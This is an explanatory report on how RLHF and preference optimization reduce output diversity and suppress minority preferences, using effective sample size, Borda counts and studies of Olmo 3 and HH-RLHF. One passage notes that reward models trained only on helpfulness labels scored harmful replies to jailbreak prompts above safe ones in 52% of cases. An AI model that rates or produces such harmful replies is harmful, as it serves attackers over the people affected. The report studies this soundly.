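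Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, calculated the ESS of whole answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with answers that were ten updates old. The ESS fraction collapsed first, then KL rose sharply and accuracy dropped. Their remedy, VCPO, scales the learning rate with the square root of the ESS fraction, so updates are smaller when ESS is low. It also changes the baseline that training subtracts from the rewards. With VCPO, the model scored 71.6% on 500 test problems, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training, and used about 30% less computing time.

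Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured ESS for individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while a fixed copy of the model generated the training samples. The ESS fraction fell below one half at step 11, when the average log-weight was only −0.15 nats per token. At that step, the model began to diverge from ordinary training by more than the usual difference between two runs. By step 30, the divergence was 152 times that difference. Their method therefore updates the generating copy whenever the ESS fraction falls below one half.

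If the log-weights had been normally distributed, the ESS fraction would have stayed above one half until the average log-weight reached −0.35 nats, at step 14. It fell earlier because most tokens hardly changed while a few changed a lot. So the normal model, which already gives very low ESS fractions at a moderate KL, may still overestimate ESS for real language models.

These results support using ESS to detect when a few samples dominate an update, which is close to its original use. Neither paper uses ESS to measure how varied the answers are, and their data suggest that it would be a poor measure for long texts. The weight of a text is the product of its tokens' weights, so if every token had an ESS fraction of one half, independently of the others, a 20-token text would have an ESS fraction of about one in a million.

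Even an unintended change can have this effect. In another test, Li, Zhou and Lan generated answers with a compressed copy of the current model, which stored the same parameters less precisely. The token probabilities differed by only about 0.02 nats per token, but the differences added up to 8.9 nats over long answers. A typical long answer would have an importance weight of about 0.0001. Since the weights must average 1, a few rare answers would carry almost all of the total, and the ESS fraction would be close to zero. Yet training with the compressed copy worked as well as ordinary training once they corrected for the differences, and there is little reason to think that the copy's answers were much less varied.

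### How to report it

ESS is still worth reporting if readers can tell what it measures. Researchers should name the reference model and give the ESS for each prompt, or at least the median and range across prompts, because an average can hide prompts with very low ESS. For long texts, they should also state whether the weights apply to tokens or to whole answers.

The number of draws and the model they came from are just as important. An ESS of 3 from 1,000 reference draws is close to the minimum, so it is better to report the ESS fraction as probably below 0.3% than as an estimate of 0.3%. The average weight shows whether the sample missed a large part of the tuned distribution. KL can be estimated from the tuned model's own answers even when ESS can't be measured, and exp(−KL) is an upper limit on the ESS fraction.

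Finally, a developer should calculate a semantic measure, such as Graph Entropy or the Vendi Score, for the same number of answers from each model and with the same embedding. If the ESS fraction is 0.001 and the Vendi Score hasn't changed, the model probably gives different answers from before but not fewer kinds of answer. If the Vendi Score has fallen from 40 to 5, the model has lost variety.

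## How much diversity do trained models lose, and was it worth keeping?

In the most detailed study so far, fully trained language models kept little more than a third of the variety in meaning that their base model had, where a base model is one that has learned only to continue text. But much of that loss came before preference optimization, and some of the lost variety consisted of wrong outputs.

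### Early claims about RLHF

The belief that RLHF makes models repeat themselves comes partly from a post about a model that wasn't trained with RLHF. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply every time, and when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, hardly changed its replies at 1.4 and soon turned them into nonsense at 1.9. The older model davinci varied far more. Janus blamed RLHF, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI hadn't used it on text-davinci-002.

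According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than training it with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. One commenter objected that the reply measured only the randomness of the next token. A model can word each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party.

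The correction shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning. Preferences could still be responsible, because picking highly rated samples also filters by preference.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues then compared the stages of training directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They first taught the base model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They then applied RLHF with β = 0.05 and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries, but about as likely to contradict one another. In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference, perhaps because their metrics suit short outputs.

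They also tested best-of-16, but their main results compare its summaries only across different posts. On two of three metrics, those summaries were about as varied as SFT's or more so. The ESS fraction of 0.12 for best-of-16 describes repeated answers to a single prompt, so these results neither support nor contradict it.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the diversity of RLHF summaries instead of raising it. This is hard to explain from the objective alone, because with a large enough penalty the exact optimum is the SFT model, with all its diversity. The extra loss of diversity may have come from the training process.

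### The loss at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss through a newer family of models, Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and value-laden conversations, and drew 16 answers per prompt. The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from the same base model:

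- **Think** learned by SFT from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Its developers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with automatic checkers and no KL penalty.
- **Instruct** went through the same stages with different data. Its SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
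- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity with four metrics: the number of distinct word sequences, the average distance between embeddings, how often answers contradict each other, and the Vendi Score. The table shows how much the embedding measure changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

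| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score, which can reach 16, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. The score uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation. The wording of the answers, however, often became more varied. On story prompts, the finished Think model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

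Some of the steepest losses were on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects. Think and Instruct both lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, and SFT alone removed 75 percentage points in Think and 65 in Instruct.

The loss attributed to preference optimization therefore depends on the reference model. Think loses 62% of its diversity relative to the base model but nothing overall relative to its SFT checkpoint, because DPO takes it from 38% to 34% of the base model's diversity and reinforcement learning brings it back to 38%. After SFT, Instruct falls from 62% to 34% of the base model's diversity, a loss of about 45%. RLHF normally uses the SFT model as its reference, so an ESS calculated from that reference would not count any diversity that SFT had already removed.

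Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Two teacher models write similar answers, so a model that imitates them has little variety left for DPO to remove. The comparison can't establish this, since Instruct's SFT stage started from a model that had already collapsed, and its preference data differed too. But the explanation fits Kirk and colleagues' result. Their SFT model learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries, a much broader source than two language models, and it still had plenty of variety for RLHF to remove.

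Other studies agree that SFT reduces diversity but disagree on how much the later stages add to the loss. *The One-Word Census* (2026) sampled one-word answers from several open models, including Olmo 3, and found that SFT caused most of the narrowing, while DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. Part of the change at SFT came from the model learning to answer at all, because base models just continue the text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, fell at every training stage, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. That study measured how surprising each new answer was given the previous ones, which requires no embedding model.

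RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety partly because training had changed it so little, at least as measured by GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero's result therefore isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can match the other models' quality while losing almost no variety.

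### Wrong answers and good ones

A model can become less varied by making fewer kinds of mistakes, and few users would object to that. To distinguish this from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distances among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If the distance falls as much among correct answers as among all answers, the model is losing good answers, but if it barely falls among correct answers, the lost variety was mostly errors.

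They attribute 83% of the drop on IFEval to genuine narrowing. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can check, and many different replies can pass. They put the genuine share at 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The averages in their tables imply higher shares, about 91% to 95% for IFEval and 62% to 65% for MBPP, so the exact split is uncertain. The share for IFEval is well above that for MBPP in both sets of figures.

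Measuring the distance among correct answers also requires a model to give at least two correct answers to the same problem. A weak base model does this on fewer problems, and probably on easier ones, so its score and the tuned model's score cover different sets of problems.

*The Illusion of Diversity* avoids this problem with a matched test of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on mathematics with the usual GRPO algorithm, the other with GRPO plus a bonus for effective entropy. The test used the 441 problems that each model solved correctly at least eight times in 32 attempts, and took exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model. A program then grouped the solutions by strategy, using a similarity threshold set from human judgements. The model trained with the bonus used 2.68 strategies per problem on average, compared with 2.31 for the other. Higher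 accuracy can't explain the gap, because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions.

Effective entropy itself would not have shown this, because it combines accuracy and variety. If s is the probability that the model answers correctly, and H is the entropy among its correct answers, the definition works out as

effective entropy = s·H − s·ln s

Suppose a reference model is right 25% of the time and divides its correct answers equally among 40 solutions. Its effective entropy is 1.27. After tuning, the model is always right but uses only ten of the 40 solutions, equally often. Its effective entropy rises to 2.30, even though it no longer produces three quarters of the correct solutions. The ESS fraction is 0.0625, which is 0.25 for removing wrong answers times 0.25 for narrowing the range of correct ones.

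The same mixture of quality and variety explains an apparently contrary finding. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models are more diverse than SFT models when only valid outputs are counted. They asked models for 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result, and two valid programs were duplicates if they gave the same outputs.

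In its simplest form, their measure is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of programs drawn. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all 8 are different. It scores 0.25. After tuning, 28 of 32 are valid but only 14 of those are distinct, so it scores 0.44. The score rises even though half of the valid programs are now repeats.

In the experiment, preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations above SFT models on a pairwise version of the measure, but 1.31 standard deviations below them among valid programs only. The first result matters to a user who wants as many different working programs as possible from a fixed number of attempts, while the second matters to one who wants to know whether the model has stopped using certain solutions.

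Quality may also explain a disagreement about model size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a language model to label features of stories, such as the setting and the main character's name, and found that larger instruction-tuned models generally told less varied stories. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models had greater quality-weighted diversity in creative writing, but without the weighting, their larger models were also slightly less diverse.

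### What variety is useful for

Variety among correct answers is useful in majority voting, where a developer draws many answers and returns the most common one. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, since 16 nearly identical answers are little better than one. A single answer from Think was still more accurate than the base model's vote.

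Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. An RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning step turned off both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. Diversity can also help when a program can check every answer. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (88% against 81%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98% against 96%).

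Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is a poor measure of diversity because one correct answer is enough for success, however many other correct answers the model has lost. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that trains a model on its own outputs, using three random seeds for each. On GSM8K, GRPO made answers less varied and the other method made them more varied, but their pass@8 and pass@32 scores overlapped heavily.

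Some ways of recovering variety just bring back bad outputs. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that turning off Think's reasoning step doesn't restore diversity. This is true for most of their tasks, but the diversity score for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. With reasoning off, a language model judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%.

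For stories, the trade-off is harder to judge. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, while a language model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That judge compared only two stories at a time, so its choices couldn't reflect how similar each story was to the other 15 from the same model. The 97% is good evidence that individual stories improved, but not that someone who asked for ten stories would prefer the tuned model's set.

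### One long answer in place of several

A trained model can also combine in one answer what the base model would spread across several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, with five answers per question.

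The chat model's answers to the controversial questions were about twice as similar to one another as the base model's, by a simple measure of shared words. But they were also much longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37. Most of the base model's answers argued for either yes or no. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and this consistency made its answers alike.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful information. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered the contents of each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers containing something the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model lost little high-quality information.

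Suppose a base model answers yes 45% of the time, no 45% of the time and presents both sides in the remaining 10%. If the tuned model always presents both sides, the ESS fraction is at most 0.1, which would count as a large loss of diversity even though every reader now sees both positions. Embedding measures have a similar problem because they compare whole answers and don't count the ideas within each one.

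The argument applies best to questions whose answers can be combined in one reply. A long reply can list six explanations of a historical event, but one story can't contain six different plots without becoming a different kind of story. Even when the question calls for arguments, a reply can mention a view without making the best case for it. The study also relied on GPT-4 to judge coverage, and five answers from a small base model could easily miss a useful but uncommon point. Karouzos and colleagues take a middle position, attributing most of the loss to quality control on some tasks and very little on others.

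### Measuring ESS on the same models

None of these studies reports ESS. Researchers could add it, because open families such as Olmo 3 include the checkpoints on both sides of each stage. For each prompt, they would need to:

1. Choose the reference model, such as the SFT checkpoint for a study of DPO.
2. Draw answers from the reference model and the tuned model with the same sampling settings.
3. Estimate the KL divergence from the log-probabilities of the tuned answers under both models, which gives the usual upper limit on the ESS fraction.
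4. Sort the answers from both models into groups, such as the position taken or the strategy used, and estimate each group's share under each model.
5. Calculate the ESS fraction for the groups, along with the Vendi Score of each set of answers.

For the groups, the formula is

group ESS fraction = 1 / (sum of (share under π)² / (share under π_ref))

Averaging weights within a group can only raise the ESS fraction, as with repeated outputs in best-of-N, so the group ESS fraction is a second upper limit. It ignores differences in wording that most users don't care about. For example, the base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems and Think solved 93%. If those rates held for every problem, sorting answers into right and wrong would give a group ESS fraction of 0.64. Any lower value for a finer grouping would come from shifts in probability among the right answers or among the wrong ones.

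Groups are especially useful for models that reason before they answer. The probability of Think's final answer is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to that answer. The probability of the reasoning and the answer together is easy to calculate, but the base model rarely writes such reasoning, so weights based on it would be enormous even if the final answers had hardly changed.

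Sixteen answers per prompt are too few to estimate the ESS fraction reliably. A group with a 5% share under the reference model has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 draws. If it then appears among the tuned model's answers, its estimated weight is infinite and the estimated ESS fraction is zero. With 100 draws, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

The sampling settings can cause the same problem. Karouzos and colleagues used top-p sampling, a common rule that discards the least likely tokens at each step. If the rule removes an answer from the reference model but not from the tuned model, the true weight is infinite. Sampling from the full distributions avoids this, but the result then describes a setting that users may not see.

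Researchers should also calculate the ESS for all of training directly instead of multiplying the fractions for its stages, because a later stage can reverse an earlier one, as reinforcement learning partly did for Think. For the question about pets, tuning from 50/50 to 90/10 and then back gives fractions of 0.61 and 0.36. Their product is 0.22, but the final model is identical to the original, so the overall ESS fraction is 1.

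## Do outputs that a minority prefers disappear first?

Preference optimization first removes the outputs with the lowest rewards, regardless of who prefers them. Outputs that only a minority prefers often have low rewards, because developers usually pool all raters' choices into a single reward model. But some of these outputs have average or high rewards, and they can keep or gain probability.

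### Rare, unpopular and low-scoring outputs

How often the reference model produces an output, how many people prefer it, and how high its reward is are different quantities that are easy to confuse. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Some of its replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. The reference model might still mention the grant in half of its replies, so information that only a minority wants needn't be rare.

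The formulas for the weights depend on the reward, not on how many people prefer an output. Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies mention the grant, and no two replies are identical. The group's retention is its share after optimization divided by its share before, and it depends on where these replies rank by reward:

| Rank of the 10% group | Share after best-of-4 | Retention | Share after best-of-16 |
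|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 0.01% | 0.001 | practically 0% |
| Same rewards as everyone else | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Top tenth | 34% | 3.4 | 81% |

If the group's replies rank at the bottom, best-of-4 returns one only when all four draws come from the group, which has probability 0.1⁴. If they rank at the top, best-of-4 returns one unless all four draws come from outside the group, so the probability is 1 − 0.9⁴.

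The overall ESS fraction after best-of-4 is 0.44 in every row, because it depends only on N. Calculating the ESS fraction for just two categories, the group and everything else, gives 0.90 when the group nearly vanishes and 0.60 when it more than triples. A low ESS fraction therefore does not show that outputs a minority prefers have become rarer.

A rare output can even take over. For KL-regularized reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the optimal share of the strategy with the highest reward:

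share ≥ q / (q + (1 − q) · exp(−Δ/β))

Here q is the strategy's share of output under the reference model, and Δ is how far its reward exceeds the next-best strategy's. With β = 0.1, a strategy that the reference model uses 1% of the time makes up at least 99% of the output after optimization if Δ is 0.92. In the Bradley-Terry model, a strategy with that lead wins about 71% of comparisons with the next-best strategy.

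*SAGE* (2026) uses the term "low-density suppression" for rare correct answers staying rare because the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities. The optimum retains these answers at the same rate as common correct ones, so it doesn't make them disappear first. Actual training may, however, because a batch of 16 answers misses a group with a 1% share 85% of the time.

Rare outputs can also be missing from the preference data, in which case raters can't choose them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that ordinary sampling under-represents answers that reflect traditional values and survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security).

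### How pooling raters sets the ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on many people's choices ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats another randomly chosen output. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the tuned model. At the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, outputs with higher Borda scores have higher importance weights π/π_ref. The outputs with the lowest Borda scores therefore lose the largest share of their probability.

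Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is the average of an output's percentile ranks in the raters' own rankings. If a minority makes up a share m of the raters, then

Borda count = m · (average rank among the minority) + (1 − m) · (average rank among the majority)

Suppose 20% of raters place an output at their 95th percentile. If everyone else places it at their 5th, its Borda count is 0.23, well below the average of 0.5. If everyone else places it at their 50th, its Borda count is 0.59. Pooling therefore penalizes a minority's favourite if the majority dislikes it, but not if the majority is indifferent.

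An output can lose most comparisons even if the majority dislikes it only very mildly, because a comparison records which output a rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant benefits each low-income student by 10 points and harms every other student by 1 point. If 20% of students have low incomes, the average benefit is 1.2 points, but the reply that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

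With more than two options, an output that few people would choose first can have the highest reward. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A argues for a ban, B argues against it and C presents both sides.

- 45% of raters rank A first, C second and B last.
- 45% rank B first, C second and A last.
- 10% rank C first and are evenly divided between A and B.

C beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, while A and B tie. C's Bradley-Terry reward is therefore ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than theirs. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, a tilt with β = 0.1 gives C 79% of the time, although only 10% of raters would choose it first. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and mention the criticism that this rewards blandness. This tendency may be one reason the chat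 model that Lake and colleagues studied presented both sides so often.

Some developers replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before training, so a 51/49 split counts as much as a 99/1 split. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many other outputs they beat by majority vote.

Many users have at least one minority preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If users split 80/20 on each of these independently, 49% are in the minority on at least one, though only 0.8% are on all three.

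Some outputs that a group of raters prefers are bad. HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of these prompts. The figure was 25% for a model trained on both kinds of label and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. Few developers would want to keep these harmful replies.

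### Deleting a group at little cost

A KL budget does very little to protect small groups. If tuning deletes a group whose share under the reference model is a, and leaves all other outputs in their old proportions, each surviving output has a weight of 1/(1 − a). As with any filter, KL is the logarithm of that weight, −ln(1 − a), and the ESS fraction is the weight's reciprocal, 1 − a.

Removing a group of outputs and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor deletes the group with the lowest possible KL and the highest possible ESS fraction. For a group that makes up 10% of the reference model's outputs, the KL is 0.105 nats, about half that of best-of-2, and the ESS fraction is 0.9. The KL of best-of-4, 0.64 nats, is enough to delete 47% of the reference model's outputs.

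An ESS fraction of 0.9 doesn't imply that any group has vanished, either. When rewards are normally distributed, a weak exponential tilt can also give a fraction of 0.9, but the tenth of outputs with the lowest rewards keeps 54% of its original probability.

ESS does guarantee something for larger groups. For a group of share a, the definition of chi-squared implies

retention ≥ 1 − √(chi-squared · (1 − a)/a)

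With an ESS fraction of 0.9, chi-squared is 0.11, so a group with a 20% share keeps at least a third of its probability, and one with a 50% share keeps at least two thirds. Groups with a share of 10% or less have no guarantee. Strong optimization leaves ESS fractions far below 0.9, so the guarantee is rarely useful.

Forward KL would be infinite after such a deletion. But as Dymetman notes, language models typically give every possible text some probability, so the measured value would usually be finite. If a group's share falls from 10% of answers to one in ten million, forward KL is 1.29 nats and reverse KL is still about 0.105. Each further tenfold drop adds 0.23 nats to forward KL and almost nothing to reverse KL. Reporting each group's retention is more direct, but requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter.

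### How an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999%

Even a group with half of the reference model's output can nearly vanish if most raters prefer the alternative. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for a choice between two outputs. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). The exponential tilt divides this gap by β and exponentiates it, so

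π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

An 80/20 split gives preference odds of 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, these become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If the reference model produces the two outputs equally often, the tuned model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. The table shows how often the optimum gives the majority's choice:

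| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | ESS fraction at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% | 0.96 |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | practically 100% | 0.52 |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% | 0.50 |

With two outputs that start equally likely, the ESS fraction can't fall below one half, as under best-of-N. At β = 0.1, the minority's choice appears in 1.7% of answers when preferences split 60/40 and in about one in a million when they split 80/20. The ESS fraction differs by only 0.02 between the two cases, while forward KL rises from 1.35 to 6.2 nats.

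Slocum and colleagues argue that this would also remove harmless variety, such as the choice between synonyms, because the optimum would use one of the words nearly all the time. Whether that happens depends on β and on how raters split. If they split exactly 50/50, the proportions don't change, and a 51/49 split produces a strong imbalance only when β is close to 0.01. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without any KL penalty, the optimum always gives the single output with the highest reward, so even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0.

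Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many outputs by assuming the Plackett-Luce model, in which the share of raters who would choose an output first is proportional to exp(r). This assumption can fail badly when raters are polarized. In the example about banning cars, the first-choice shares are 45%, 45% and, for the balanced answer, 10%. With β = 0.1, the many-output formula predicts that the balanced answer appears about once in seven million replies, but with the pooled reward model it makes up 79% of replies.

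Real training usually stops short of the optimum. In an idealized version, each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(η · r), where η is the step size, and rescales. After k steps the result is a tilt with β = 1/(kη), so stopping early is equivalent to choosing a larger β. If the reference model gives two outputs equally often and raters split 80/20 between them, the tuned model reaches 80/20 when kη = 1, 94/6 when kη = 2 and 99.9/0.1 when kη = 5. Stopping early preserves more of the output the minority prefers, but the lowest-reward outputs still lose the largest fraction of their probability. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards collapse is similarly attributed to maximizing expected reward, with a KL penalty only opposing it.

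The proposition also doesn't specify whether the 20% have a different preference or made a mistake. If all the disagreement comes from mistakes, turning 80/20 into 99.9999% works like a majority vote, which is what a developer would want. Slocum and colleagues say that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF and that much of this may be random noise. But two raters would disagree on about 37% of pairs either if every rater made random mistakes a quarter of the time or if a fixed quarter of the raters consistently preferred the opposite, so the rate alone doesn't show which is happening. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish the two cases.

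Experiments support both views. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) simulated minority image preferences by reversing some labels at random, and training became much less effective as more labels were reversed. But random reversals are noise by construction, and the paper acknowledges that real minority preferences may follow a pattern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites research that attributes disagreement to genuine differences between people.

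*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement between raters about toxicity. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with training on every individual rating, 0.229 with averaged ratings, 0.158 with majority votes and 0.039 with only the unanimous cases. Dissenting ratings therefore contained useful information, but the experiment didn't measure whether models still produced outputs that a minority preferred.

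Slocum and colleagues' evidence for the amplification is indirect. A Mistral-7B model became more overconfident on multiple-choice tests after DPO, which has the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. But those questions have correct answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when raters hold different values.

### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

The minority's choice can lose even more probability if the reference model already favours the majority's choice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two imbalances multiply. If the reference model and the raters both favour an output 80/20, the odds at β = 1 are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so the tuned model splits 94/6 instead of matching the raters' 80/20. This happens even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly,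 so better preference data wouldn't fix it.

In the next table, 20% of raters prefer the output in question, and the reference model gives it different shares:

| Share under the reference model | Share after tuning, β = 1 | Retention, β = 1 | Frequency after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.29 | 1 in 4 million |
| 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 1 in 1 million |
| 80% | 50% | 0.63 | 1 in 260,000 |
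| 99% | 96% | 0.97 | 1 in 11,000 |

At β = 1, an output that is very likely under the reference model stays common even though most raters prefer the alternative. At β = 0.1, the raters' split multiplies the alternative's odds by about a million, so even an output that started with a 99% share nearly disappears.

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove the bias. They also say that early stopping reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the optimum itself is biased. They propose a change to the penalty called preference matching, and Slocum and colleagues propose another called soft preference learning.

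The tuned model can't produce an output that the reference model never produces, however many people want it, and ESS doesn't count its absence as a loss. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit to majority behaviour. A KL penalty that uses the fine-tuned model as its reference may then preserve the bias.

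Xiao and colleagues tested for preference collapse with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They used 20% of a preference dataset based on HH-RLHF for supervised fine-tuning, 40% to train the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they drew two responses and divided the reference model's probability of the first by the sum of its probabilities for both. The result was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

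They suggest that differences in length may explain this, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each extra token has an average probability of one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. But the low probability of one long response is weak evidence of how rarely the model expresses a particular view, because a huge number of different long responses could express it. A better test would add up the probabilities of all responses that express the same view.

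The researchers also measured how far the tuned model's relative probabilities for the two responses differed from the reward model's preferences. After standard RLHF with β = 1, the average KL divergence was 2.23 nats for Llama and about 1.2 for OPT. A model would score about 2.2 if it always gave the response that the reward model gives only an 11% chance of being preferred. But Llama's reported KL from its reference model was only 0.01 nats, apparently per token, so much of the mismatch probably existed before RLHF.

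These experiments compared pairs of responses, not groups of people. Raheja and Pochhi cite Xiao and colleagues for the claim that preference collapse disproportionately affects groups under-represented in the data, but testing that claim requires experiments that vary the mix of raters.

### Experiments with minority raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) varied the mix of groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved a lower bound on how much worse a model trained on a single reward serves a group than a model optimized for that group alone. The bound is proportional to (1 − the group's share) and to a measure of how distinctive the group's preferences are. If two groups have equally distinctive preferences, the bound for a tiny group is at most twice the bound for a group that makes up half the population.

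One small experiment used simulated preferences to train GPT-2 to write film reviews. An 80% majority preferred positive reviews, and a 20% minority preferred short ones. After RLHF with a single reward model, the reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

Pooling alone doesn't explain this result, because the majority was nearly indifferent to length. If the majority chooses at random between two equally positive reviews and the minority always chooses the shorter one, the shorter review wins 60% of comparisons and should receive a higher reward. Perhaps the reward model failed to learn this weaker signal, or longer reviews had more room for praise.

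Chakraborty and colleagues ran their larger experiment on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. They varied the ratio between two groups with different preferences and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. They then ran RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the resulting model with the original according to each group's preferences. The accuracies below cover one pair of groups, and the win rates are averages over three pairs, calculated from the paper's results.

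| Majority : minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
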